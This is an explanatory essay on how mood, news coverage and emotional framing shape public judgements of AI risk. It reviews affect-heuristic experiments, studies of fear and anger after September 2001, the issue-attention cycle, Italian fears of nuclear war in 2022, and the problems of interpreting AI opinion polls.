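# Mood, news cycles and emotional framing in public judgements of AI risk

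## How feelings enter judgements of risk

Pollsters and psychologists study public opinion about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and governments increasingly follow it to learn which laws voters will back. These risks range from fraud and lost jobs to extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all people. Few members of the public can check the technical arguments about any of them. They judge AI much as they judge other hazards, partly from what they have heard and partly from how it makes them feel. What they have heard depends a good deal on the news cycle, the rise and fall of coverage of a subject over days, weeks or months. If alarming headlines can raise the worry that pollsters measure, and a quieter period can lower it again, a law based on that worry may outlast public support for it.

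In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) compared five American surveys for Our World in Data and found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

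It is harder to know what a person means by such an answer, which could express passing unease, an estimate that catastrophe is likely, or a wish for the government to step in. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s, mostly using nuclear power, pesticides and food additives as examples.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Experts and lay people tend to mean different things by "risk". In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained that experts' ratings of how risky an activity is are close to the number of people it kills in a year. Lay people can estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of risk depend on other qualities of the hazard. Two clusters of qualities matter most. The first is dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. The second is unfamiliarity, or "unknown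 risk", which is higher when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Someone who fears a nuclear plant more than a motorway may know the death counts and be judging these other qualities as well.

For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in the IT sector, to rate seven digital hazards on seven-point scales. Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, was the only hazard rated high in both dread and unfamiliarity. The workers also dreaded malware, phishing and identity theft, but felt familiar with them.

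The scores are more modest than that description suggests. Generative AI averaged 4.39 for dread, a little above the middle of the scale and below malware at 4.73. It stood out for unfamiliarity, scoring 4.50 against 3.56 for the next most unfamiliar hazard. The workers rated its riskiness at only 3.94, compared with 6.34 for the theft of passwords and bank details. The questionnaire probably contributed to these results. It described generative AI as software that creates original content and listed it among threats to a person's own accounts and devices, so workers who feared for the job market or for humanity had no way to record that fear.

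Workers who dreaded AI more also rated it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Their unfamiliarity with AI was almost unrelated to how risky they rated it (−0.05). Dread has also held up better than unfamiliarity in larger work. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) analysed ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. One dimension, made up largely of dread and fatality, correlated 0.82 with judged risk. The second explained barely more of the variation than several others did, and a hazard's newness was associated with dread as much as with a separate dimension. The researchers concluded that a model with only two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, may be too simple. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, on American perceptions of Covid-19 and mpox, also found that answers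 to the standard questions did not always group into those two dimensions. For AI, then, dread is the safer predictor of judged risk.

### The affect heuristic

The leading account of how a feeling such as dread becomes a numerical risk rating starts from affect, a quick feeling that something is good or bad. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) add in *The affect heuristic* that a person may have such a feeling without being aware of it. People who use the affect heuristic judge a thing's risks and benefits by how they feel about it, so things they like seem safe and useful, and things they dislike seem dangerous and useless.

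Researchers came to the idea that feelings shape judgements of risk through an odd pattern in their data. People tend to judge riskier things as less beneficial. Survey respondents see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse. In reality, risk and benefit rise together if they are related at all, because societies tend to forbid things that are both dangerous and useless.

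In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing from their overall impression of it, because this is far quicker than weighing evidence. The impression comes from the positive and negative tags that earlier experience has left on their mental images of the thing. On this account, someone with a bad impression of a nuclear plant will judge its risks to be high and its benefits low.

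A rival explanation doesn't involve feelings. When asked about risk, people might subtract the benefits and report the net risk, and when asked about benefit, they might subtract the risks. This would also make the two ratings move in opposite directions. Finucane and her co-authors ran two experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

Their first experiment used time pressure. Hurrying people should strengthen the pattern if they reach it through a quick feeling, but weaken it or have no effect if they reach it by careful subtraction. Fifty-four psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to chemical plants, for risk and then benefit, or in the reverse order. Half of them took as long as they liked. The other half had a 5.2-second countdown, after which the computer beeped until they clicked.

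For each of the 23 items, the researchers then checked whether the students who rated it riskier also rated it less beneficial. The average correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. The correlation was more strongly negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, and for alcoholic drinks it went from 0.07 to −0.71. However, the groups were small, at 28 and 26 students. When the researchers computed the correlation within each student's own ratings, the gap narrowed to −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The result is in the expected direction, but the evidence is limited.

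The other experiment bears more directly on news. Undergraduates at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. (The paper gives their number as 213 in one place, but its four groups add up to 219.) Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated everything again. One group read only that the risks were high, another only that they were low, a third only that the benefits were high, and a fourth only that they were low. Students who read about benefits learned nothing about risks, so they had no direct reason to change their risk ratings.

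After students in one experiment read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text had not mentioned benefits. Across the twelve combinations of technology and text, shifts in the rating that the text addressed correlated −0.75 with shifts in the other rating. The pattern was less consistent among individuals. The texts moved the rating they addressed in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time, and moved against the prediction the rest of the time.

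*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment two decades later with the original texts and 1,552 people, half American and half British. The correlations across the twelve combinations were −0.87 and −0.84. Reading that benefits were high lowered judged risk by 0.62 points out of ten. Reading that risks were high lowered judged benefit by 1.01, and reading that risks were low raised it by 0.74. Contrary to prediction, people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to see it as more dangerous. There were already hints of this in the original data. Perhaps people know that useless things are seldom dangerous, or perhaps dull news about benefits does not stir much feeling. Information about risk changed judgements of benefit more than information about benefit changed judgements of risk, which matters for a technology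 whose coverage is often about danger.

Neither team measured how people felt about the technologies, so neither could show that affect produced the shifts. Efendic and colleagues confirmed that information about one attribute, risk or benefit, changes judgements of the other, but they left open why. People may, for example, take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the two scales would overlap even without any feeling involved.

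In *Language modality influences risk perception*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) gave Americans descriptions of little-known technologies, such as a wireless charging mat, either as text or as a recording. The descriptions covered both advantages and disadvantages. In their second study, with 389 people, listeners rated the technologies slightly less risky than readers did (5.48 against 5.82 on a nine-point scale) and slightly more beneficial (7.51 against 7.32). The wording was identical, so the difference did not come from information about the technologies. Listeners also said they liked the technologies more, which accounted for part of the difference in ratings. A third study found no such effect for nuclear energy, pesticides or genetically modified food, on which people already have settled views.

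### The same pattern for AI

None of these experiments included AI, but surveys suggest that the inverse relation holds for AI too. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found that people who saw more social risk in AI saw less social value in it.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI raises living standards". They rated each statement's likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, the last from negative to positive. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in overall value between statements. Benefit had the stronger association, with a rise of one standard deviation in perceived benefit going with a rise of 0.71 in value, while the same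 rise in perceived risk went with a fall of 0.50. The fit is probably this close partly because averaging smooths out disagreement between people. Rating a statement as positive or negative is also close to reporting affect.

Their more useful result is that how good or bad people thought a given AI future would be had no significant relation to how likely they thought it was. A pollster who finds that the public dislikes a prospect would still need to ask whether people expect it to happen.

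### Feeling, belief and policy preference

Affect, mood and emotional framing are easily confused. Affect is a feeling about the thing being judged, such as unease at the thought of AI. Mood is a background emotional state that need not be about the thing being judged, such as gloom after a bad week or a sad story on another subject. Emotional framing is a communicator's presentation of a subject in a way meant to evoke a particular emotion, such as fear or hope. Efendic and colleagues distinguish affect from mood by the source of the feeling. Unease that arises from reading about a technology's hazards is part of the judgement, while irritation the person already felt is not, though it may still influence the judgement. A news cycle can influence judgements through affect, mood or framing, and the remedies differ. Unease produced by frightening facts about AI may be a reasonable response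 to evidence, but unease produced by an unrelated disaster gives no information about AI.

Public responses to AI risk need to be separated into feelings, beliefs and policy preferences. A feeling is a reaction, such as concern or excitement. A belief is a claim about the world that could be true or false, for instance that AI will probably cause a mass loss of jobs by 2035. A policy preference is a view about what someone should do, such as making AI companies get a licence before they train large models.

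A person's feelings about AI, estimate of its risks and views on regulation do not always match. Someone may feel uneasy about chatbots, think human extinction very unlikely, and still want strict licensing because a relative lost money to a voice-cloning scam. Someone else may put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten but oppose licensing because they expect other countries to keep developing AI without it. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) describes two ways of handling danger: "risk as feelings", which is fast and intuitive, and "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. Either can lead to the same survey answer, so the answer alone does not show which one a respondent relied on.

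*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public views of AI and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although the words mean different things. Nearly 60% of the studies were surveys, and about 12% were survey experiments, which can show what causes people's answers. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, was almost absent from these studies, although most arguments about extinction concern this kind of system. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, found many studies of which risks people perceive but little systematic research on how they come to perceive them.

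The distinction matters to lawmakers because they need public support that lasts after the news that prompted a policy has faded and after people learn what the policy costs. Asking people how concerned they are does not measure whether their support would last in either case.

### Reading a poll about AI

Roser's comparison makes a good exercise because he chose the five surveys for their use of probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Quinnipiac called randomly generated phone numbers. Pew, Gallup, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos questioned members of online panels that they had built by random recruitment, mostly by post. Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. He pointed to one opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% agreed.

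Even a random sample can differ from the population by chance. A simple random sample of 1,397 people, the size of Quinnipiac's March survey, has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, and weighting usually widens it. Two such polls have to differ by nearly four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and many reported shifts in opinion are smaller than that.

The answer options also affect the results. Pew let people choose a middle option between concern and excitement, and 37% took it. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm and 34% good, leaving at most 11% for every other answer. The negative share is close to Pew's 52%, but the positive share is nearly four times Pew's 9%. Plausibly, many people who lean mildly towards AI choose a middle option when there is one, while people who dislike AI do not. However,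 the middle option is not the only difference between the questions, since Pew asked about a feeling and Quinnipiac about an expectation. A headline that "only 9% of Americans are positive about AI" would therefore be misleading, even though it accurately reports the answers to Pew's question. Opinion leans negative under every wording in Roser's set, but the size of the gap depends on the wording.

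In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser adds the 35% who were somewhat concerned to the 38% who were very concerned, and writes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. This is a short step from feeling to belief. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "somewhat concerned", and so could a person who puts it at one in two. The question did not cover probability or what the government should do. Concern about AI in daily life is vaguer still, because it does not specify whose daily life, and people tend to expect bad outcomes to be less likely for themselves than for comparable others, which is known as optimism bias.

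To show that opinion has moved, a pollster has to ask the same question again, with the same wording and answer options, of a sample drawn in the same way. Roser's five surveys, which ran between March and October 2026, could easily be misread as a trend. For example, Quinnipiac's 55% for March and Pew's 52% for June don't show that alarm was easing, because the two polls asked different questions.

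Even a proper survey series can change its wording. In Pew's, the ratio of concerned to excited Americans rose from about two to one in November 2021 to more than five to one in June 2026, with the same answer options and the same panel. But the 2021 question opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", while later versions dropped the definition and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew reports the answers as one trend, and the rise is large enough that the missing definition probably does not explain all of it. Over those nearly five years, though, people used AI products as well as reading about them. Measuring what a particular month of news did to opinion requires surveys taken shortly before and shortly after it, with identical wording.

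## Sad news stories and unrelated dangers

Even identical polls taken before and after a month of bad news cannot isolate the effect of the news, because prices, elections and wars can change opinion in the same weeks. Psychologists avoid this problem with experiments in which they give one group a sad story and another a dull one, then ask both how dangerous various things are. Often the story has nothing to do with those dangers. If sadness about one subject raises estimates of danger in another, an air crash could increase worry about AI in a week with no AI news.

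### A death in the newspaper

*Affect, generalization, and the perception of risk* (1983) reports the classic experiments, by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky. Participants read a short newspaper-style report of one person's death, then estimated how often people die of many different causes. Reading the sad report raised their estimates across the whole range of causes, and for other unwelcome events.

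After participants read about a death, their estimates rose as much for causes very different from the one in the story as for similar causes. The two psychologists had expected a report of a death from one illness to bring other illnesses to mind, and so to raise estimates for those more than for floods or murders. When participants read about a fortunate event instead, their estimates fell by a comparable amount.

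This pattern suggests that the story worked through mood rather than information. A report of one death gives readers almost no evidence about how often people drown, but a low mood could affect every answer they give. If the story had worked by supplying a vivid example, its effect should have faded as the causes became less like the one in the story.

Later work has also weakened the idea that news distorts people's estimates mainly by supplying examples. The psychologist Thorsten Pachur re-analysed an influential study of media coverage and risk judgements, together with two later studies. According to Becker's (2024) summary for the Technical University of Munich, news reports covered dramatic deaths far more often than their real frequency warranted, but Pachur could not confirm that people's estimates were distorted in the same way.

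### Fear and anger after September 2001

Johnson and Tversky's result fits a simple theory that any unpleasant feeling makes the world look more dangerous. Lerner and Keltner challenged that theory in *Beyond valence* (2000). Valence is psychologists' word for how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. They proposed that each emotion inclines people to see new events the way they saw the event that provoked it. Fear comes from situations that seem uncertain and outside a person's control, so frightened people see uncertainty elsewhere too. Anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. Hazards seem riskier when they are uncertain and hard to control, so fear should raise judgements of risk and anger should lower them.

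In November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, who answered at home through their television sets. The study, published as *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), used real news coverage to evoke fear and anger. One of the researchers, in an account that appears in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008), describes pilot tests that identified which clips about the attacks frightened people and which angered them.

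Fear raised people's estimates of risk and led them to plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The same pattern held for the fear or anger that respondents already felt. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), fear raised estimates even for dangers unrelated to terrorism, and angry people favoured tougher policies than frightened people did.

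Respondents gave very high estimates whatever emotion they felt. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that they put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Even the lower figure would have come true only if attacks had affected more than 50 million people. The gap between the two figures is a clear case of optimism bias.

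Frightening and enraging clips pushed risk judgements in different directions, so unpleasantness alone cannot explain the effect. A researcher who measured only how bad people felt would have missed this difference, and averaging the two groups might have made the news appear to have no effect.

*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) compared people who lived within 100 miles of the site with people in the same sample who lived further away. The people nearby judged terrorism more likely to harm them, but they did not give higher estimates for routine dangers such as other violent crime. Living close to a disaster presumably upsets people, and if that mood raised every estimate equally, their estimates for routine dangers would probably have been higher too.

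The evidence that anger lowers judged risk is weaker than the evidence that fear raises it. The national experiment compared frightened people with angry people but had no neutral group, so the gap between them could come mostly from fear. *Bush v. Bin Laden* (Mandel and Vartanian, 2010) added a neutral group. In 2006, 120 students in Toronto each watched a frightening scene from *The Silence of the Lambs*, an enraging scene from *My Bodyguard*, or a neutral film of abstract shapes. They then rated the threat posed by either Osama bin Laden or George W. Bush.

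The films produced the intended emotions. On a scale from 0 to 8, students reported average fear of 4.60 after the frightening scene and 0.79 after the shapes. Neither fear nor anger changed the threat ratings, though with about 40 students per film the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Mandel and Vartanian also cite earlier research on terrorism and natural disasters in which more fearful people judged the risk of death to be higher, while anger was unrelated to judged risk.

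Students who felt more negative overall after the film did tend to find the man more threatening, though the correlation was modest (0.24). Their feelings about him explained the link. Students who felt worse reacted more negatively to his picture, and those who reacted more negatively saw him as more of a threat. A bad mood caused by other news could affect judgements of AI in the same way. Gloomy people may like AI a little less and, through the affect heuristic, may then judge it more dangerous.

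### Anger at companies and fear of machines

Journalists can report the same AI incident as a story about reckless executives or about a machine that nobody controls, and the two versions may stir different emotions. Giner-Sorolla found that people felt more anger towards a terrorist group the more unjust it seemed, and more fear the more powerful it seemed. By analogy, a report that a company hid a safety failure should mostly anger readers, and a report that a system escaped its developers' control should mostly frighten them.

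If the 2001 result carries over, the angry readers would give lower estimates of the danger from AI than the frightened ones, but would want tougher measures. They might also look harder for causes. Using the same national study, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* that anger led people to give more causal explanations for the attacks than sadness did. After a wave of such coverage, polls could show rising support for fines and prosecutions while belief in extinction risk stayed flat or fell.

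The effect of anger on perceived risk depends on what people are angry about. In *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, Ferrer and Ellis (2021) pooled eight experiments with 5,336 people to compare emotions about a danger with emotions about something else. Anger about something else lowered perceived risk, but anger about the danger itself raised it. When both kinds of emotion changed perceived risk in the same direction, emotion about the danger had the larger effect.

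On this evidence, someone still angry about a corruption scandal might judge AI slightly less dangerous than usual, while someone angry that an AI company hid a safety failure would judge it more dangerous. The 2001 experiment looks like an exception, since its clips and its questions both concerned terrorism. But it had no neutral group, so anger may have raised estimates there too, only by less than fear did. Ferrer and Ellis are probably the better guide to coverage of AI companies, because most of the anger it provokes would be about AI, though they describe their evidence as preliminary.

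### Estimating a danger and choosing a gamble

Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten is different from deciding whether to accept that chance in return for faster medical research. The decision depends on the estimate, but also on how much a person values the research and how willing they are to gamble. Bad news could change the estimate, the willingness to gamble, both or neither.

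Garcia Campos and Lempert (2025), in *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, tested whether negative news affects choices. They ran two online studies, registering their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants watched a news video of about two minutes, either on a car crash or on changes to a train timetable, and then spent two minutes writing about their feelings. Next, they chose repeatedly between a certain $5 and a gamble for a larger sum of up to $120. All the money was hypothetical.

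In half the gambles, participants saw the exact odds, such as a 50% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of nothing. In the other half, a grey bar hid between 5% and 74% of the odds. People who avoid gambles with known odds are risk-averse, and those who avoid gambles even more when part of the odds is missing are ambiguity-averse. Garcia Campos and Lempert expected the crash video to increase both tendencies.

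The crash video upset people but did not change their choices. In the larger study, with 229 people recruited online, the average score for negative feeling rose from 13.4 to 18.9 after the crash video and barely changed after the timetable video. Those who had watched the crash took the gamble with known odds 48.1% of the time, against 47.7% for the others. They avoided the ambiguous gambles slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. The pattern was the same in the smaller study, with 74 people, mostly students.

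A study may find no effect because it was too small, so the researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit each hypothesis. In the larger study, the choices were about seven times as likely if the video had no effect on risk aversion as if it had one. For ambiguity aversion, the ratio was nearly four to one. The researchers regard this as moderate evidence that the video had no effect.

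The results do not contradict Johnson and Tversky. When participants can see the odds on the screen, they have no frequency to estimate, so a low mood has little to distort. The ambiguous gambles left some room for pessimism, so the lack of an effect there is harder to explain, but guessing what a grey bar hides is still very different from recalling how often people die in fires. Garcia Campos and Lempert also suggest that people may have known the video had upset them and so kept that feeling out of their choices. On this view, mood affects a decision only when people mistake it for a reaction to the decision itself.

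The crash video also raised fear and anger, whose effects could have cancelled each other out. The researchers found no sign in either study that people who became more frightened gambled less, and they found no relation between anger and gambling. But they used only one upsetting video, and a car crash may not have the same effect as weeks of alarming coverage.

### How large the effects are

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people. On average, more frightened people estimated risks as higher or took fewer of them, with a correlation of 0.22. Fear accounted for about 5% of the variation between people. The average includes studies of both anxious personalities and frightened moods, and the link was strongest among people with anxiety disorders. In experiments that induced fear, the average correlation was 0.15.

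A correlation of 0.15 is small for any one person but could matter in a poll. If half the public would ordinarily say that AI will do more harm than good, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 62% among people who had just been frightened. This is a rough upper estimate, because it assumes that everyone saw the frightening item just before answering and that fear affects views of AI as much as it affected the tasks in these experiments.

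Wake and colleagues also found that individual correlations varied widely, from −0.52 to 0.84. Studies that induced stronger fear did not show larger effects. The average was almost the same for estimates of risk (0.17) as for risky choices (0.19), so whether a study measured estimates or choices explains little of the variation in this collection.

The results for anger also fit poorly with Lerner and Keltner's theory. If anger lowers judged risk, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from calm ones, but the average effect was 0.13 in comparisons with angry people and 0.25 in comparisons with calm people. The difference could be chance, as only 15 of the results involved an angry group, but it does not support the idea that fear raises judged risk and anger lowers it, compared with a neutral state.

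Larger and more careful recent studies have mostly found weaker effects. In *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman repeated three experiments that Lerner and Keltner published in 2001, with 780 Americans. The results supported Lerner and Keltner's theory for general optimism and for optimism about positive and ambiguous events, but not for optimism about negative events or for preferences between gambles. An AI catastrophe is a negative event, but it is also ambiguous because people disagree about how likely and how controllable it is, so either result could apply to it.

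The strongest evidence on choices is *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, a 2026 study of 7,000 people. Its film clips made people calm, happy, afraid, sad or angry, and participants then took risks for real money. The study found no difference in risk-taking between people who saw pleasant clips, unpleasant clips or none. Some smaller studies disagree. Masters and colleagues (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that emotions carried over to how people valued gambles, especially those with unclear odds, but only in men. Given the larger study's result, an effect found only in men needs replication before anyone relies on it.

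Evidence on estimates of real dangers is scarcer and more mixed. *Powder Fever and Its Impact on Decision-Making in Avalanche Terrain*, a study of skiers' decisions, found that films changed how participants felt but not how risky they judged avalanche terrain to be. But *The Influencing Mechanism of Incidental Emotions on Risk Perception*, a laboratory study of brain responses, found that people in a negative emotional state overestimated risk. Inducing the emotion can also be difficult. In pilot work for *The effects of emotional state and information framing on risk decision-making*, Cheng, Burns and Revie could not make people fearful with Lerner and Keltner's method, so they used disturbing pictures instead.

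### From other bad news to AI

None of these experiments measured judgements of AI, so they provide no direct evidence that unrelated bad news changes those judgements. The closest is the affect-heuristic replication by Efendic and colleagues, which found some evidence that people's tendency to see risky things as less beneficial can depend on their mood at the time. That finding does not provide a reliable estimate of the effect for AI.

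In a simple, direct test, researchers could randomly show people a report of a fatal train crash or a dull local item, then ask how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and whether they support a specific law. They would need to ask again a week later, because the experiments on news and film clips described here mostly measured judgements in the same session. Mandel and Vartanian recount that researchers found the same split a year after the first experiment in part of the national sample, but they had induced fear and anger again, so the result cannot show how long the original emotions lasted.

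In that follow-up, *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) also found that Americans' estimates of terrorism risk changed between late 2001 and late 2002 in line with their personal experiences, but that respondents did not recognise the change. This is why pollsters should not rely on people's own accounts of how the news affected them.

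## Fear of nuclear war and nuclear power after the news faded

Most experiments on mood end within the hour, so they cannot show how long fear lasts. Surveys repeated after a real scare can cover months or years, although researchers have less control over what else changes. Pollsters and psychologists gathered this kind of evidence on the fear of nuclear war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the turn against nuclear power that followed the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011.

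### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public alarm fades comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), Downs argued that public attention to most major domestic problems in the United States follows an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
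2. A dramatic event alarms the public, who also become confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage.
5. The problem enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

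Downs's theory predicts that alarm will fade while a problem is still largely unsolved. He thought that the government agencies and programmes founded during the second stage "almost always persist" after attention has moved on. The theory does not predict whether people will also come to think the danger is smaller or stop supporting measures against it.

Downs also limited the theory to problems that directly hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people, and are not exciting enough to hold attention by themselves. Nuclear power fits fairly well, since few people live beside a reactor and many use the electricity. Nuclear war does not fit, because it threatens everyone. If fear of nuclear war also fades, it is probably not because people have learned what they would have to give up to solve the problem.

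Downs based his stages on observation rather than data. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Activity in most policy areas had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood called the cycle "asymmetric" because activity fell from its peak but did not return to its earlier level.

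The 66% figure is rough because the data for the 1930s cover only seven years, which makes the period before a 1940s peak look quieter than it was. Activity on housing also peaked in the 1940s, but it was no higher afterwards than before. A reorganised agency may also achieve nothing new. Still, the pattern supports Downs's claim that governments keep much of what they build during an alarm.

### Italian fears of nuclear war in 2022

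Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on high alert three days later. In *Apocalypse now or later?*, Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024) tracked Italian news headlines and a group of Italians over the next five months.

They searched the websites of 22 newspapers for headlines about the war during three fifteen-day periods, ending in mid-March, mid-May and mid-July. They found 921 headlines in the first period, 355 in the second and 127 in the third. (These add up to 1,403, but the paper gives a total of 1,383.) They measured the headlines' emotional tone with a dictionary of about 8,000 Italian words, each linked to one of eight emotions. Words of fear were about twice as frequent in March as in the two later periods, and words of joy about half as frequent. Tone hardly changed between May and July. The use of angry and sad words did not change significantly.

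The researchers surveyed 397 people at the end of the first period and questioned nearly all of them again in May and July. On seven-point scales, people rated how worried, afraid and nervous they felt about a possible nuclear third world war, which the researchers call "affective risk perception". They also rated how likely such a war was, which the researchers call "analytic risk perception", and one of these questions asked them for the cold judgement of a military analyst. Other questions covered how unpleasant it felt to think about a thermonuclear war at all and how closely people were following the news. The researchers did not ask about policy, so the study cannot show whether support for any policy changed.

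Worry fell sharply between March and May, then more slowly until July, a pattern similar to that of fearful words in the headlines. Judged probability fell steadily throughout, which the researchers compared with the decline in the number of headlines. They suggest that the amount of coverage affects how likely people think a danger is, while the tone affects how frightened they feel.

Feelings about the idea of nuclear war changed much less than worry or judged probability. On the study's measure of steady change over the three surveys, worry and judged probability each fell by 0.47, while the unpleasantness of thinking about nuclear war fell by 0.09. Part of the gap comes from the scale. Almost nobody reported pleasant feelings about thermonuclear war, so the researchers merged the upper options, which left less room for movement. The result still makes sense, because people can decide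 that a war has become less likely without disliking the idea of it any less.

Women were more worried than men in March, and their worry fell faster. The paper's abstract describes women as more resistant to change, but its results show the opposite. Older participants were also more worried than younger ones at the start, but their worry fell more slowly. Differences between individuals accounted for more than half of the variation in worry, so the change over five months was small compared with the gap between anxious and calm people.

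### Why the Italian study cannot show cause

News coverage and public opinion changed together, but the study cannot show that one changed the other. All 397 participants lived through the same three periods of national news, so the comparison between news and opinion rests on only three points in time. With so few points, two unrelated trends can easily have the same shape.

The match between probability and the number of headlines also depends on the graph's scale. The count fell by 566 headlines between March and May and by 228 between May and July, so in absolute terms it dropped steeply and then slowed, as worry did. It declined steadily only in proportional terms, falling each time to a little over a third of its previous level. The data therefore do not establish that the amount of news affects belief while its tone affects feeling.

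The most likely alternative explanation is the war itself. Lauriola and colleagues cite a chronology of official statements in which nuclear threats were most frequent in February and March, dropped markedly in May and had largely stopped by July. Fewer threats would give newspapers less to report and readers less to fear, even if the newspapers' tone influenced no one. Readers could also influence newspapers, if editors drop a subject once the public loses interest. The researchers warn against a causal reading and note that they did not measure the influence of family, friends or social media.

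The study's measure of news exposure does not solve the problem. It combined a question about watching the news more often with one about giving it up, and the answers agreed only weakly. The headlines came from a search for the war in general, not for nuclear war. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were much younger than the Italian population, with an average age of 28.

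The first survey also came too late to capture the peak. Google searches for "nuclear war" in Italy were highest on the day of the invasion and had halved by 13 March, when the survey began. By July they were back to about their pre-war level. Nobody had surveyed the participants before the invasion, so the study cannot show whether their worry returned to normal or stayed somewhat higher.

These results fit the fading that Downs described, but they do not show that the fading was unjustified. If the nuclear danger shrank between March and July, people were right to worry less in July. The same doubt applies to any fall in worry that pollsters record after a burst of alarming news, including the fall in AI worry after 2023.

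### How far opinion on nuclear power fell after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The public already knew about nuclear power, and pollsters had asked about it for decades, so this case should allow a cleaner comparison of opinion before and after.

The two polls that reporters quoted most often are harder to interpret than they look. WIN-Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011) covered 47 countries between 21 March and 10 April. According to Together Magazine, it found that favourable views of nuclear power fell from 57% to 49% after the accident, while opposition rose from 32% to 43%. Ipsos' *Sharp World Wide Drop in Support for Nuclear Energy* (2011) reported a fall in support twice as large, from 54% to 38%, in an online survey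 of 18,787 adults in 24 countries in April.

Ipsos calculated the 54% from respondents' memories. It asked the 62% who opposed nuclear power when they had come to that view, and 26% of them said the Japanese crisis had decided it. Ipsos added this group, about 16% of the whole sample, to the 38% who still supported nuclear power. The calculation assumes that people remember their earlier opinions correctly and that everyone the accident turned against nuclear power had previously supported it. The WIN-Gallup poll also appears to have relied on memory for its earlier figure. Americans questioned about terrorism in 2001 and 2002 did not recognise how their own estimates had changed, so recalled opinions are weak evidence of a shift.

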